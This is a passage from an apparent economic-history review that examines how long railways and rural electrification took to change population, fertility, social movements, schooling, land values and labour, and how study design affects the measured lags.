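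Berger and Enflo built instruments from old plans for the Swedish network. In 1845 Count Adolf von Rosen proposed a national system of private railways. He failed to raise the money, but the surveys along his routes made them cheaper to build on later, and several state lines followed them. Berger and Enflo also calculated low-cost routes between the network's end points. A small town on the cheapest path between two cities could get a railway without having any special prospects.

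In the basic case, if towns on a planned route were 60 percentage points more likely to get a railway than other towns, and grew by 12 percent more, the estimated effect of a railway is 12 / 0.6 = 20 percent.

Berger and Enflo also looked at lines that had been proposed but not built by 1870, and found effects close to zero. If planners had just picked towns with good prospects, those towns should have grown even without trains. This is good evidence, but it does not rule out every problem. For example, terrain where a railway was cheap to build was probably cheap for roads too.

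An instrument also measures the lag only for the lines it predicts. Görges and colleagues used least-cost paths between important Danish market towns, which mostly predict the main lines. The parishes on those lines connected early and responded less, so the estimate applies more to them than to parishes on the later branch lines.

People may also act before the line opens, for example by buying land or building shops once the route is public. If 3 of the eventual 10 points came in the year before opening, a researcher who used that year as the base would report a final effect of 7. Callaway and Sant'Anna allow for this by moving the base back a chosen number of years, δ, to year *g* − δ − 1. Records of when a company got its concession or started work can help the researcher choose δ. A larger δ requires the researcher to assume parallel trends over more years.

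### Gaps in the data and where the data end

Population figures usually come from censuses, which don't show when a change happened between one census and the next. Görges and colleagues had censuses for 1850, 1860, 1880 and 1901, and they grouped parishes by the interval in which they were connected to the railway. A parish connected in 1861 is in the same group as one connected in 1880, though by the 1880 census the first had had trains for about nineteen years and the second for less than one. A population response that looks immediate in data like these could have taken most of two decades.

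A range is a more honest way to report such a lag, because an effect that is absent at one census and present at the next began somewhere between them. Exact opening dates can narrow the range. If one town connected in each year from 1860 to 1869, a single census in 1880 would show towns at every interval from eleven to twenty years after connection. The researcher could then trace how the effect changed over those years, provided the towns responded alike. Yearly records are better still, and the Danish researchers had them for schools and community houses.

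The data may also end before the effect stops growing, which statisticians call *censoring*. In the example, a researcher whose data ended in year fifteen would see an effect of 5 percent, might take it for the final size, and would then estimate a half-effect lag of twelve and a half years instead of fifteen. This mistake always makes the estimated lag too short, so published half-effect lags for slow changes are probably too short. If the last several estimates in the profile are still rising, the published lag is a minimum.

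### Relative and aggregate effects

A railway can make connected towns grow by drawing people from unconnected ones. Suppose a railway reaches one of two towns of 1,000 people each, and 100 people move there from the other. The connected town grows by 10 percent and the other shrinks by 10 percent, so a difference-in-differences estimate gives an effect of 20 percentage points, even though their combined population has not changed. The 20 points are the *relative* effect, the difference between connected and unconnected places. The *aggregate* effect, the change in the whole society, is zero.

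Berger and Enflo found signs of this in Sweden. Railway towns outgrew unconnected towns close to the network by the widest margin, but grew at essentially the same rate as towns more than 90 kilometres away, which probably lost few people to them. The simplest reading is that most of the gain came from neighbouring towns. But remote towns differ in other ways and may have been growing for other reasons, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure the aggregate effect either.

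Comparing connected and unconnected parishes can also understate the railway's effect. If young people from unconnected parishes attended a school near a station, those parishes gained from the railway too.

Dropping close neighbours from the controls reduces both errors, but an event study still can't estimate the aggregate effect. The constant for each year in the event-study equation, βₜ, removes the effects of wars and harvests, but also anything the railway did to every place at once. If trains carried national newspapers that made politics less local in every parish, with or without a station, an event study would find no effect, however large the change was. The same applies to effects that came through a national law, a national party or a national price.

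Relative and aggregate effects can differ in timing as well as size. If people move to railway towns within a few years but the country as a whole changes only after a generation, a five-year lag would be accurate for the relative effect but much too short for the aggregate one.

Researchers can partly address this by comparing larger units, such as counties or whole countries, so that more of the moving happens inside each unit. But there are fewer large units, and their rollouts overlap more in time. With whole countries, researchers have only a handful of national series and again face the problem of matching trends.

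## Railways: population, movements and schools

Companies and governments recorded when railways reached thousands of towns and villages, and for some countries censuses and membership lists survive for the same places. Economic historians have mostly used these records to study whether railways changed where people lived, how many children they had and which movements they joined. They have usually estimated how soon the changes came only as a by-product of that work, and in at least one case they assumed the timing.

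### Population

Sweden's first steam line opened in 1856, and the state built the main lines of the network over the next fourteen years. Trains were about ten times as fast as earlier transport, halved passengers' costs and cut freight rates by three-quarters. In 1860 the state also abolished the internal passports that had restricted moves from the countryside, which left people freer to move in response to the railways.

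Berger and Enflo found 27 percent extra growth in towns with an early line, largely at the expense of towns nearby. Spread evenly from 1855 to 1870, that is about 1.6 percent a year. The true pace was probably faster, because many of these towns got their trains partway through the period.

After 1870 private companies built so much track that within two decades the towns left out of the first wave had, on average, more connections per inhabitant than the towns in it. The early towns still grew faster until about 1900, so people did not simply follow the railway. The population gap then stabilized, and most of it remains today. The onset lag in Sweden was therefore at most 15 years, and the gap took about 30 years to stabilize counting from 1870, or about 45 counting from 1855. The half-effect lag depends on the final size of the gap. If that was below 54 percent, half of it had appeared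 by 1870.

Berger and Enflo think the early growth was enough by itself to make the gap outlast the advantage that caused it. Swedish towns were so small that a modest boost could change their long-term growth, as people and firms kept settling where others already were. The early towns had also acquired schools, electricity works and further railways, and people may stay near such expensive, long-lasting investments. But Berger and Enflo found that these investments explain only a small part of the difference in size today.

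England and Wales had a denser network much earlier. In *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales*, Bogart, You and colleagues (2021) followed 9,489 parishes, townships and hamlets. The population of places that had a station by 1851 grew an extra 0.87 percent a year until 1891, or about 41 percent over the forty years. But a station made almost no difference in the 60 percent of places that were least populated in the 1801 census. Places less than 3 kilometres from a station gained, while those 3 to 15 kilometres away grew more slowly than places more than 20 kilometres away. Büchel and Kyburz, cited by Bogart and colleagues, found a similar pattern over shorter distances in Switzerland, with an extra 0.6 percent growth a year in municipalities with a station and losses 2 to 8 kilometres away.

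Bogart and colleagues also estimated how concentrated the population would have become if there had been no stations in 1851. The largest 5 percent of places held 55 percent of the population in 1851 and 68 percent in 1891. On their most cautious estimate, the 1891 figure would have been 62 percent without the stations, so railways would account for a little over two-fifths of the increase.

The forty-year window gives little indication of when the growth came. It also covers a large change in train use. Railway journeys per head rose from less than one in 1841 to 20 in 1881 and 32 in 1911. A town that grew slowly after 1851 and quickly after 1871 might have responded late to the railway, or promptly to the increase in train use.

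Erik Hornung found that railway access also significantly raised the growth of towns in Prussia. Görges and colleagues estimated that a railway raised a Danish parish's population by about 6.5 percent. That gain came entirely from parishes that got their line after 1860, whereas in Sweden the early lines mattered most.

Some of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. Berger and Enflo compared towns, whereas Görges and colleagues compared Danish parishes, which had about 800 people on average. Görges and colleagues also treated a parish as connected if track ran through it, even if no train stopped there. Population is still their firmest result. They looked at six census outcomes, including manufacturing jobs and migration from other counties. When they added controls for other differences between parishes to their preferred method, only the population effect, now about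 5 percent, remained statistically significant.

### Births

Local population can change because people move or because they have more children. In nineteenth-century England, migration was the main cause. Between 1801 and 1851 the industrial counties grew 38 percent more than the average county, but their surplus of births over deaths was only 6 percent higher. Researchers disagree about whether railways raised or lowered births.

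The broadest study found that railways kept births up. Fertility was falling across much of Europe in the late nineteenth century (in the United Kingdom the birth rate dropped by a third between 1880 and 1910). Ciccarelli, Fenske and Martí Henneberg (2023), in *Railways and the European Fertility Transition*, asked whether railways hastened that fall or slowed it. They measured each region's *market access* in each decade from 1840 to 1940:

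market access = Σ *P* / *τ*^8.22

The sum runs over all other regions. *P* is another region's population in 1830 and *τ* is the time it takes to travel there. Because the exponent is large, a region that takes twice as long to reach counts only about 1/300 as much. The populations are fixed at their 1830 values, so market access rises only when new track shortens a journey.

Regions with better access had more children. If access had stayed at its 1830 level, European fertility would have been 8 percent lower on the eve of the First World War. The regions that gained the most access between 1870 and 1910 went through the same fertility decline as those that gained the least, but roughly a decade later.

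Ciccarelli and colleagues also provide the best evidence on timing. They regressed fertility on market access in the current, previous and next decades together. With controls, the coefficients were 0.044 for the current decade and 0.106 for the previous one. The coefficient for the next decade was close to zero, which is consistent with fertility not already changing before the track came. Read as a lag profile, these estimates imply that about 30 percent of the effect arrived in the same decade as the improvement in market access and 70 percent in the decade after. Without controls, the split is closer to 40 and 60. Either way, half the effect took around ten years to arrive. The lag could be longer, because the regression would miss any effect two decades later.

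Other researchers have found everything from a rise to a large fall:

| Place | Effect of railways on fertility |
|---|---|
| Europe, 1840–1940 | Higher |
| England and Wales | About 3 percent higher locally |
| Denmark, 1850–1901 | None detected |
| Chile, 1860–1920 | None detected |
| United States, 1850–1910 | Lower |

The English figure comes from Galofré-Vilà and the Chilean result from Forero, Gallego and Tapia. The American entry is based on Guldi and Rahman, who found that market access reduced fertility, and on Katz's *Railroads, Economic Development, and the Demographic Transition in the United States* (2018), which found that being closer to a railway did too, using data on 1,490 counties. Katz predicted where track would go by drawing straight lines between major cities. The lines changed as new cities grew (Chicago was the 21st largest American city in 1850 and the second largest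 in 1910), so a county could end up on a likely route without having done anything to attract a railway. A county 10 percent closer to a railway had a total fertility rate 2.55 percent lower and a literacy rate 1.17 percent higher.

The most likely explanation for the different signs is that railways pushed fertility both up and down. Trade raised incomes, which let couples marry earlier and afford more children. But it could also make schooling more valuable and bring paid work for women, and both gave parents reasons to have fewer children. Better rail access was associated with more women being married by their early twenties in the regions Ciccarelli and colleagues studied, but with later marriage in the counties Katz studied.

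The pattern within Europe supports this account. The positive effect on fertility appears in richer regions but not in poorer ones, and mainly in countries with little schooling and few women in paid work. In the United States, more than 90 percent of white adults could already read in 1840, and Katz found that fertility fell most in the counties that were already most developed, where industries needing skilled workers grew. So development seems to strengthen the effect, and schooling may determine whether railways raise or lower fertility. The evidence on schooling is weaker, because Ciccarelli and colleagues had figures on schooling and women's work only for whole countries, so other differences between those countries could explain the result.

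Katz's estimate also looks too large to apply everywhere. The average county was 64 kilometres from a railway in 1850 and 4.5 kilometres in 1910. If fertility fell by 2.55 percent for every 10 percent reduction in distance, that change would have cut total fertility by nearly half, but total fertility fell by 17 percent. The estimate may hold only for counties that got a railway because they lay between two growing cities.

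Katz found no trend in most outcomes before the railway arrived and clear trends afterwards, which is some evidence on timing. But the fertility measure available for every census is the number of children aged about 5 to 18 per woman aged about 20 to 44. A baby born the year after the first train would not be counted for at least five years, and a sudden change in births would take about eighteen years to show up fully, so part of any lag measured this way comes from how the measure is defined.

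If income affects fertility quickly and schooling affects it slowly, fertility could rise after a railway arrives and fall later. An average over several decades might then show no effect because the rise and fall cancel out.

### Movements and meeting places

Sweden's temperance societies, free churches, trade unions and left-wing parties together had about 700,000 members in 1910, in a country of 5.5 million. They had different aims but all wanted wider voting rights. Melander (2020), in *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation*, traced their spread through 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910, while the railway network grew from 6,000 to 14,000 kilometres. Like Berger and Enflo, Melander used early plans for the network to isolate the effect of railways on places that got a line because they lay on a convenient route.

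Municipalities nearer to a railway were more likely to have a movement, and their movements had more members. Melander reports that doubling the distance to the nearest line lowered the chance of having any movement by 9 percentage points, when about half of all municipalities had one in a typical year. (The distances are on what is nearly a logarithmic scale, so a doubling strictly gives about 6 points, and 9 points corresponds to a distance about 2.7 times as great.)

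The share of municipalities with a movement rose from 12 percent in 1881 to 76 percent in 1910, and Melander attributes about 11 percent of that rise to better railway access. This may be too high. Without using the early railway plans, the estimated effect of distance is only a seventh as large, and railways would explain less than 2 percent of the spread. Melander prefers the larger figure, partly because elites may have steered lines away from places where people were organising, and because errors in the old maps would hide some of the effect. On either estimate, most of the growth in Swedish movements had other causes.

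Melander's evidence on how the railway helped the movements spread is more convincing. In 173 municipalities with a state-run station, movements spread where more passengers arrived, whereas freight volume made no difference. Controlling for telegraph stations and newspaper circulation hardly changed the results. This fits historians' accounts of the movements, which depended on visits from preachers and agitators. It also makes it less likely that the movements spread simply because the railway brought prosperity, although towns could have attracted both travellers and movements for some other reason.

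The study provides almost no evidence about the length of the lag. Melander related each year's movements to the distance from the railway one year earlier. This is sensible, since the maps show the network at the end of each year and a new branch takes time to organise, but it sets the lag at one year instead of estimating it. If people typically founded a temperance society eight years after the first train, the regression would still produce a single estimate, which would not reveal the eight-year delay.

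In Denmark, the railway had little effect on folk high schools or community houses before the 1880s, but the gain in population was already clear in the 1880 census. These estimates by Görges and colleagues suggest that economic change came first, although they write in their summary that it came with a lag and that "the new ideas arrived earlier".

The institutional results are also sensitive to the choice of method and controls. The old regression's increase of 4 percentage points for community houses disappears under the Callaway and Sant'Anna method. For folk high schools, that method gives an increase of 1.6 points, which is large when only about 3 percent of parishes had a school in an average year, but it shrinks to 0.02 points with controls added. Görges and colleagues reply that the controls are unnecessary because parishes with and without a railway looked much alike in 1850, and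 that an average over the whole period hides effects that came late. The point about late effects is fair, but the argument against controls is weaker, because parishes that looked alike in 1850 could still have developed differently over the next fifty years.

The delay may partly reflect the timing of the movement behind the community houses, which was gathering strength in the 1880s. When Görges and colleagues grouped parishes by the decade in which they got a railway, only those connected in the 1880s were significantly more likely to have a community house, by nearly 9 percentage points. Parishes connected in the 1860s showed no such gain, so having a railway for longer does not seem to have helped. One significant result among several decades could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the movement's timing mattered more than the railway's.

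Cooperative creameries came later still. In 1915, 56 percent of parishes without a railway had a cooperative creamery, and the share was about 11 points higher in parishes with a railway. This correlation is for a single year, after the network was nearly complete, so it does not show the time lag between railways and creameries.

### School inspectors

Görges and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that Swedish railways also helped school inspectors to monitor education. The state had created the inspectorate in 1861 to push parishes into paying for permanent schools. Many parishes preferred cheaper schools that moved from village to village, and many priests thought that children needed little beyond the catechism. Inspectors could not overrule parishes in this period, but they could embarrass them in annual reports. They had to visit the parishes first, and one inspector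 spent 262 days of 1862 away from home, often travelling by horse-drawn carriage.

By 1868 the railway had made some school inspectors' journeys easy. Where both the school district and the inspector's home district had a station, the share of children in permanent public schools was about 17 percentage points higher than elsewhere. A station in the school district made little difference if the inspector's home district had none. This comparison helps separate the effect of inspection from that of any general prosperity the railway brought, which should have reached the schools regardless of where the inspector lived. Children in districts that inspectors could reach by train were also more likely to learn geography and history, which the state wanted taught, but the evidence for this is weaker.

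These figures come only from 1868, so they can't show how the effect grew. The first Swedish line was then twelve years old and the inspectorate seven, so whatever the inspectors achieved by train took at most seven years. It was quick partly because the state had a specific purpose for the trains and had appointed people to carry it out.

### A protest on finished lines

The Temperance Crusade of 1873–74, a wave of protest by American women against the liquor trade, moved faster than any of these. García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim found that railways and the telegraph helped it spread. Most of the lines it needed already existed. Katz notes that by 1860 the United States had more miles of railway than the rest of the world combined.

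The Crusade began more than forty years after the first American railway opened to the public in 1830, but it spread in less than two years. The forty years are almost meaningless as a lag, because nobody in 1835 was waiting for the railway in order to protest against saloons. Once a network is in place, it can help spread a new movement as soon as one begins, and the delay then depends on how quickly people hear of the movement and decide to join.

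The Swedish movements show the same pattern less dramatically. The rail network began in 1856. Temperance societies and free churches were well established by 1881, but unions and left-wing parties spread widely along the network only from the late 1890s. A lag counted from the first line would therefore be at least about fifteen years longer for the unions than for the churches, though both used the same trains. To forecast effects like these, a forecaster needs to know when the movement began as well as when the network did.

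The Crusade is a poor guide to lasting institutions, however, because a protest needs people to turn up for only a few weeks or months. A union branch needs members who keep paying dues, and a folk high school needs a building and a teacher. Fast communication helps people hear of the idea for such an institution sooner, but it does less to speed up the later stages of founding one.

### Each lag from start to end

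To establish when a railway's effects appeared, a study has to estimate them at several intervals after the railway arrived and check that the outcome was not changing before then. Few of these studies do both. In the table, "partly" means that the dates narrow the lag to a range but do not show how the effect changed over time.

| Effect | Count starts | Count ends | Lag | Is the timing identified? |
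|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth of Swedish towns (Berger and Enflo) | First wave of lines, 1855–70 | Clear gap in 1870 | 15 years at most | Partly |
| Gap between Swedish towns stops widening (Berger and Enflo) | First wave of lines, 1855–70 | About 1900 | 30 to 45 years | Yes, roughly |
| Population growth in England and Wales (Bogart and colleagues) | Station by 1851 | Total growth to 1891 | Somewhere within 40 years | No |
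| Population of Danish parishes (Görges and colleagues) | Parish gets a line | Next census | Up to about 20 years | Partly |
| Higher fertility in Europe (Ciccarelli and colleagues) | Decade in which market access improves | Half of the measured effect | About 10 years | Yes, to the nearest decade |
| Lower fertility in the United States (Katz) | Railway comes nearer to a county | Fewer children at a later census | Not stated | Partly |
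| Swedish social movements (Melander) | Distance to a railway at the end of one year | Movement present the next year | 1 year, by assumption | No |
| Danish community houses and folk high schools, by local density (Görges and colleagues) | First domestic line, 1847 | Effect emerges in the 1880s | More than 30 years | Only by calendar year, and the effect is not robust |
| Permanent schools in Sweden | First line, 1856 | Higher share of pupils in 1868 | 12 years at most | No |
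| Temperance Crusade | First protests, 1873 | End of the wave, 1874 | Under 2 years | Only for the protest, not for the railway |

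## Electrification: births, deaths, settlement and conflict

Most farm families in the United States got electricity between 1930 and 1960, and the federal census counted people every ten years before, during and after that period. Towns already had power by 1930, so researchers can study its effects on farm families separately from its effects on city factories. They can also follow the same counties for forty years after the last farms got power, long enough to see slow effects that most of the railway studies would have missed.

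### Power comes to the farm

The companies that avoided farms in the 1920s had some evidence for doing so. According to Lewis and Severnini, a trade publication estimated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. When the industry's association built lines for 359 rural families, it lost 8,000 dollars on an investment of 94,000. A smaller trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, was more encouraging. From 1923 to 1928, eight farms there paid for their power but got appliances and farm machines free, and they used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. About 70 percent of it went on lights, household appliances and pumping water, and the rest on farm machinery.

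The federal Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935, lent cooperatives money to run lines to farms and helped wire the houses. According to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013), the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years. By 1955 the agency had financed 1.4 million miles of line. Two other agencies, both set up in 1934, helped households borrow for wiring and appliances.

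A washing machine saved about nine hours of work a week, and a pump saved a typical rural household from walking a mile a day for water. Yet the hours Americans spent on housework barely changed between 1920 and 1960, because families put the time they saved into other work at home, including child care. The social effect appears in the figures for infant deaths rather than in the hours of housework.

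### Infant deaths

Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960*, compared rural counties that got power at different times, mainly in the South and Southwest. Infant mortality fell substantially with access, and Lewis attributes 15 to 19 percent of the decline in rural infant mortality from 1930 to 1960 to electricity. Families with power could pump water, keep food cold and wash clothes more easily. Women's fertility hardly changed.

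The rollout took thirty years, but the lag between a county gaining access and its infant mortality falling was probably much shorter, because infant mortality counts only deaths before a first birthday. A pump installed in spring could help a baby born that summer. Most of the lag probably came from the time families took to buy a pump, refrigerator and washing machine. This is an inference from how infant mortality is defined, though, and Lewis's 15 to 19 percent would fit a lag of two years about as well as one of ten.

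### Land prices first, population decades later

Lewis and Severnini studied how electricity changed where people lived. To measure access in a way that did not depend on how promising a county was, they used its distance from the nearest large power plant. More than 600 such plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies sited them mainly for coal, water and city demand, and a typical plant generated about ten times as much power as all the rural customers within 60 miles could have used. Companies were therefore unlikely to have chosen sites to serve nearby farms, but the plants made those farms more likely to get power.

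For every ten miles closer the nearest power plant came, the value of a county's farmland rose by about 0.45 percent, house values by 0.5 percent and rents by 0.4 percent. Farm employment rose by about 25 people, in counties that averaged 2,600 farm workers, and manufacturing employment fell by 17. The farm population was shrinking across the country, so the gain in farm employment meant that counties with better access lost farmers more slowly. Total population and pay per worker hardly changed.

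In an early draft, Lewis and Severnini called the rise in farmland values immediate. Their data come from censuses ten years apart, so the lag before values began to rise could be anything up to ten years. Land prices may well respond quickly, though, because a buyer will pay more for a farm as soon as a power line looks likely.

Lewis and Severnini also used land values to estimate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its annual income to have electricity. This estimate depends on a long extrapolation. A power plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point, and they scaled that change up to a farm that went from no power to full service. If the plants raised land values in any way other than by bringing electricity to farms, the 24 percent is too high.

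The long-run comparison is between counties that got most of their improvement in access to electricity before 1940 and similar counties that got most of theirs between 1940 and 1960. The two groups had similar trends before 1930. In 1960 the early counties had about 3 percent more people than the later ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap then widened to 7 percent in 1970, 9 percent in 1980, 13 percent in 1990 and 15 percent in 2000.

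The last figure was 16 percent in the early draft, and converting the later coefficient exactly gives nearly 17. These differences are unimportant given the margin of error, roughly 7 to 27 percent, and Lewis and Severnini reached the same general conclusions in their 2020 journal article.

The onset lag was thirty to forty years, counted from the 1930s. Half of the gap that existed in 2000 had appeared by about 1973, but the gap was still widening, so the true half-effect lag is probably longer. The lag is unusual because nearly every farm had power by 1960, so the gap measures the effect of getting electricity ten or twenty years sooner. A researcher whose data stopped in 1960 would probably have concluded that the head start made no difference to where Americans lived.

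Lewis and Severnini attribute part of the gap to the growth of suburbs, as many families were leaving the cities in those decades. The historian David Nye wrote that electricity made "rural domestic working conditions" roughly equal to those in the city, so a family could move out without giving up electric light or a refrigerator. Starting a new suburb is expensive, and the first ones were built where there was already power. Their houses and shops then attracted more families, and a county that got its lines in 1950 could not catch up just by having the same electricity.

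Some of the evidence fits this well. Within 60 miles of a metropolitan area, the early counties had about 20 percent less farmland than the late ones by 2000, after adjusting for how much each had in 1930. Their house and land prices had also risen further, and a larger share of their adults had finished high school by 1990. Lewis and Severnini also argue that white families sorted into these counties, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference in the white share of the population was about one percentage point, mostly too small to distinguish from zero, and it had disappeared by 2000.

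Suburbs probably explain the form growth took near cities, but they can't explain why early power mattered nearly everywhere. Counties that got power early grew by about 14 percent if they were far from any city, compared with 17 percent if they were near one. In the early draft, the growth was concentrated near cities. For the remote counties, Lewis and Severnini point to farming. Revenue per farm worker was about 15 percent higher where power had come early, and employment in shops and construction also grew.

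The 15 percent is also a relative effect, so electricity may have affected the location of suburbs more than the number of Americans living in them.

### Did appliances cause the baby boom?

After at least a century of decline, American births per 1,000 women of childbearing age rose by more than 50 percent between 1939 and 1957. In 2005 the economists Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke proposed that household appliances were the cause. They argued that births had declined because, as wages rose, an hour spent on a child cost more in lost earnings. Washing machines and other appliances would then raise births by cutting the hours that a home and its children need, making children less expensive. In their economic model, these effects produce both the decline and the boom. However, as Vidart (2024) points out in *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility*, the model assumes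 the burst of household progress and its start in 1940.

Bailey and Collins (2009), in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*, checked that assumption and found that appliances had spread too early to explain the baby boom. In 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electricity, and essentially none had a mechanical refrigerator or washing machine. By 1940, 79 percent had electric light, 44 percent had a refrigerator and 40 to 50 percent had a powered washing machine, yet births fell for most of that time. Wages grew 2.7 percent a year between 1940 and 1960, slightly faster than in the previous two decades, which by Greenwood and colleagues' reasoning should have pushed births down.

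Bailey and Collins also gathered census figures on appliances and births for about 3,000 counties in 1940, 1950 and 1960. Counties with more appliances had fewer births, and counties where appliances spread faster tended to have smaller baby booms. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that strictly limits modern appliances, also had a baby boom, which began at nearly the same time as everyone else's, lasted as long and was about as large.

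Bailey and Collins also found evidence against a lagged version of the theory, in which the appliances of the 1920s changed what young women expected of family life and the births came twenty years later. They compared the number of children women had had by the ages of 41 to 60 with the women's access to electricity as young adults, and women with more access had fewer children. The count of children covers nearly all of a woman's childbearing years, so it should include any births that came late.

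The Amish baby boom shows that births could rise without appliances, but not that appliances made no difference to other families. The county comparisons could mislead if the places that bought appliances first would have had smaller families anyway. Lewis's study of rural counties is harder to dismiss because it relies on the timing of access, and it also shows little effect on births.

Vidart's work on an earlier period suggests why the effect was small. Between 1900 and 1940, as electricity spread, the average number of children per American woman fell from 3.8 to 2.3. Vidart linked individual census records from 1910 to 1940 to see how women responded to investments in electric power during the 1910s. Electricity had opposing effects on births. It raised women's wages, so staying home meant giving up more pay, but it also powered appliances that made child care quicker.

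To separate the two, Vidart compared women who already had children in 1910 with women who did not. Mothers rarely had paid jobs, so higher wages should have mattered less to them. The fall in births after electrification was about 83 percent smaller among mothers, a difference of 0.31 children per woman. Vidart also found that births fell further where household electricity was more expensive and appliances therefore cost more to run.

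In Vidart's model of the whole country, which uses these estimates, electricity accounted for 3.1 percent of the fall in fertility between 1900 and 1940, or about 0.05 children per woman. With the wage effect alone it would have accounted for 4.3 percent, and with the time savings alone births would have risen slightly. So the mechanism that Greenwood and colleagues proposed probably exists, but it is too small to have caused the baby boom, and before 1940 higher wages more than cancelled it.

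The wage effect came almost entirely from women who were young when electricity arrived. Older women had already made most of their decisions about children, so the effect took time to appear in the national figures.

Where few women have paid jobs, electricity can raise fertility instead. After the 1979 revolution, the Iranian government extended the grid to most villages. *Rural electrification and fertility decline in Iran* (Salehi-Isfahani and Taghvatalab, 2026) estimates that each year of electricity added 22 young children per 1,000 women in 1996 and 16 in 2006, and that the effect was twice as large in districts where fewer women worked. The paper uses a village's height above its district's average as an instrument, because higher villages cost more to connect. In a simple comparison, each year of electricity was associated with about 3 fewer young children per 1,000 women, but the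 government had probably connected the accessible villages first, and those already had smaller families.

The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe. Villages had had power for nine years on average by 1996, so the estimate implies that electricity accounted for about 200 of the 516 young children per 1,000 women in that year. The reversed sign is more credible, and is a reason not to rely too heavily on the county correlations in the baby boom dispute, which had no such instrument. Fertility in Iran fell steeply throughout, so other causes must have outweighed any increase due to electricity.

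### Jobs and strikes

Electricity first helped move American men off farms, then in the next period helped keep them there. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, studied the high-voltage lines that spread across the country between 1910 and 1940. They used each county's hydroelectric potential as an instrument, since the new lines made it possible to sell power from remote dams. In the average county, electrification raised the share of men working as operatives (semi-skilled workers, usually in factories) by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share who were farmers by 2.9 points. If the county estimates hold for the whole country, electricity accounts for more than half of the national rise in operatives and about a quarter of the fall in farmers.

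These results differ from Lewis and Severnini's because the power went to different users. Before 1940 it went mostly to factories, which drew men away from farming. Afterwards it reached farms, making them more productive and farmhouses more comfortable. A forecaster in 1935 who assumed that farm lines would have the same effect as earlier electrification would have got the direction of change wrong. Gaggl and colleagues compared only 1910 with 1940, so their estimates show only that the lag was at most thirty years.

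Women's employment responded more slowly. Vidart examined it in a separate paper on the grid expansion of the 1910s, *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* (2024). Auth describes what seems to be the same study in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, a newsletter article about poor countries today. Electricity created jobs that needed schooling more than strength, which suited women, but only those who had the schooling. Older women had left school long before, but younger ones could stay on and then take the new jobs, so women's employment rose as one generation replaced another. Gaggl and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, in which Vidart credited electricity with a third of the rise in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1960.

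Lewis reached a similar conclusion in a model of American households from 1930 to 1960. Appliances could raise or lower a mother's employment at first, but they led parents to invest more in their daughters' education, and the daughters were then more likely to work. On this account, the lag is at least as long as the time between decisions about a girl's schooling and her first job. The full effect would take several decades, until the older women had retired.

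In *More Power to the People* (2019), Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo followed the spread of the Swedish grid between 1900 and 1920 and found that strikes became more common in parishes that adopted electricity. Strikes were most common in growing industries, and the strikers were mostly demanding better terms, so electricity seems to have strengthened workers' bargaining position. Workers who had lost their jobs to the new machines did not drive the increase. The effect came within twenty years of the start of the rollout. But Swedish unions had begun to spread widely only in the late 1890s, so the same electric motors might not have increased strikes as much a generation earlier.

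### Television in Indonesia

Some of electricity's effects on culture came through the devices it powered, most clearly television. In Indonesia, the share of people with electricity rose from 58 percent in 1993 to 95 percent in 2010, while births fell. Grimm, Sparrow and Tasciotti compared 261 districts over those years in *Does Electrification Spur the Fertility Transition?* (2015). They estimated that electrification explains 19 to 25 percent of the decline, and that about a quarter of that effect came through television.

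Grimm and colleagues traced the effect in steps. More people watched television where electricity spread, and more women used modern contraception where more people watched. The government had promoted it on air as part of a family planning programme dating from 1970. Births were also lower in districts with more viewers. Programmes that showed small families may have helped, as researchers found with soap operas in Brazil. The estimate for television is less secure than the one for electricity as a whole, because Grimm and colleagues had viewing figures only for 1993 to 1998, and neither effect was significant at the 5 percent level when they put electricity and television into the same equation.

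The evidence for two other possible explanations for the fall in births was mixed. Fewer children died in homes with electricity, and parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Electricity also reduced the share of women who worked, the opposite of what Vidart found in the United States, but this did not explain the fall in births.

Grimm and colleagues related births in each year to electricity in the year before, because couples have to decide to have a child at least nine months ahead. The one-year lag is therefore an assumption, as it was in Melander's study of Swedish movements. The true lag from the arrival of the power line could be longer, since a family has to buy a television and watch it for a while before its ideas change. But it could hardly be as long as a count from 1970 would suggest, because a village that got power in 1995 also got access to broadcasts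 that people elsewhere had been watching for years.

### What had to come with the power line

Few of these effects came from electricity alone. In the table, "at most" means that the dates set an upper limit on the lag but don't show how the effect built up.

| Effect | Count starts | Count ends | Lag | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher land and house values in the rural United States (Lewis and Severnini) | Large power plant opens nearer | Next census | 10 years at most | Loans for wiring and appliances |
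| Early counties outgrow late ones (Lewis and Severnini) | Better access in the 1930s | Clear gap in 1970 | 30 to 40 years, and the gap was still widening in 2000 | Families leaving cities, or productive farms |
| Fewer infant deaths in the rural United States (Lewis) | County gets access, 1930–60 | Lower mortality by 1960 | 30 years at most, probably far less | Pumps, refrigerators, washing machines |
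| Slightly fewer births in the United States (Vidart) | Power investment in the 1910s | Births up to 1940 | 30 years at most | Paid work for women |
| More births in Iranian villages (Salehi-Isfahani and Taghvatalab) | Village first recorded with power | Young children in 1996 | About 9 years of access on average | Probably higher incomes, with few jobs for women |
| Fewer births in Indonesia (Grimm and colleagues) | Electricity in a district | Births the next year | 1 year, by assumption | Television sets, broadcasts, contraception |
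| American men move from farms to factories (Gaggl and colleagues) | 1910 | 1940 | 30 years at most | Long-distance lines, factory jobs |
| More American women in paid work (Vidart) | Grid expansion in the 1910s | Younger women enter work | Roughly a generation | Schooling |
| More strikes in Sweden (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo) | Grid spreads from 1900 | More strikes by 1920 | 20 years at most | Growing industries |

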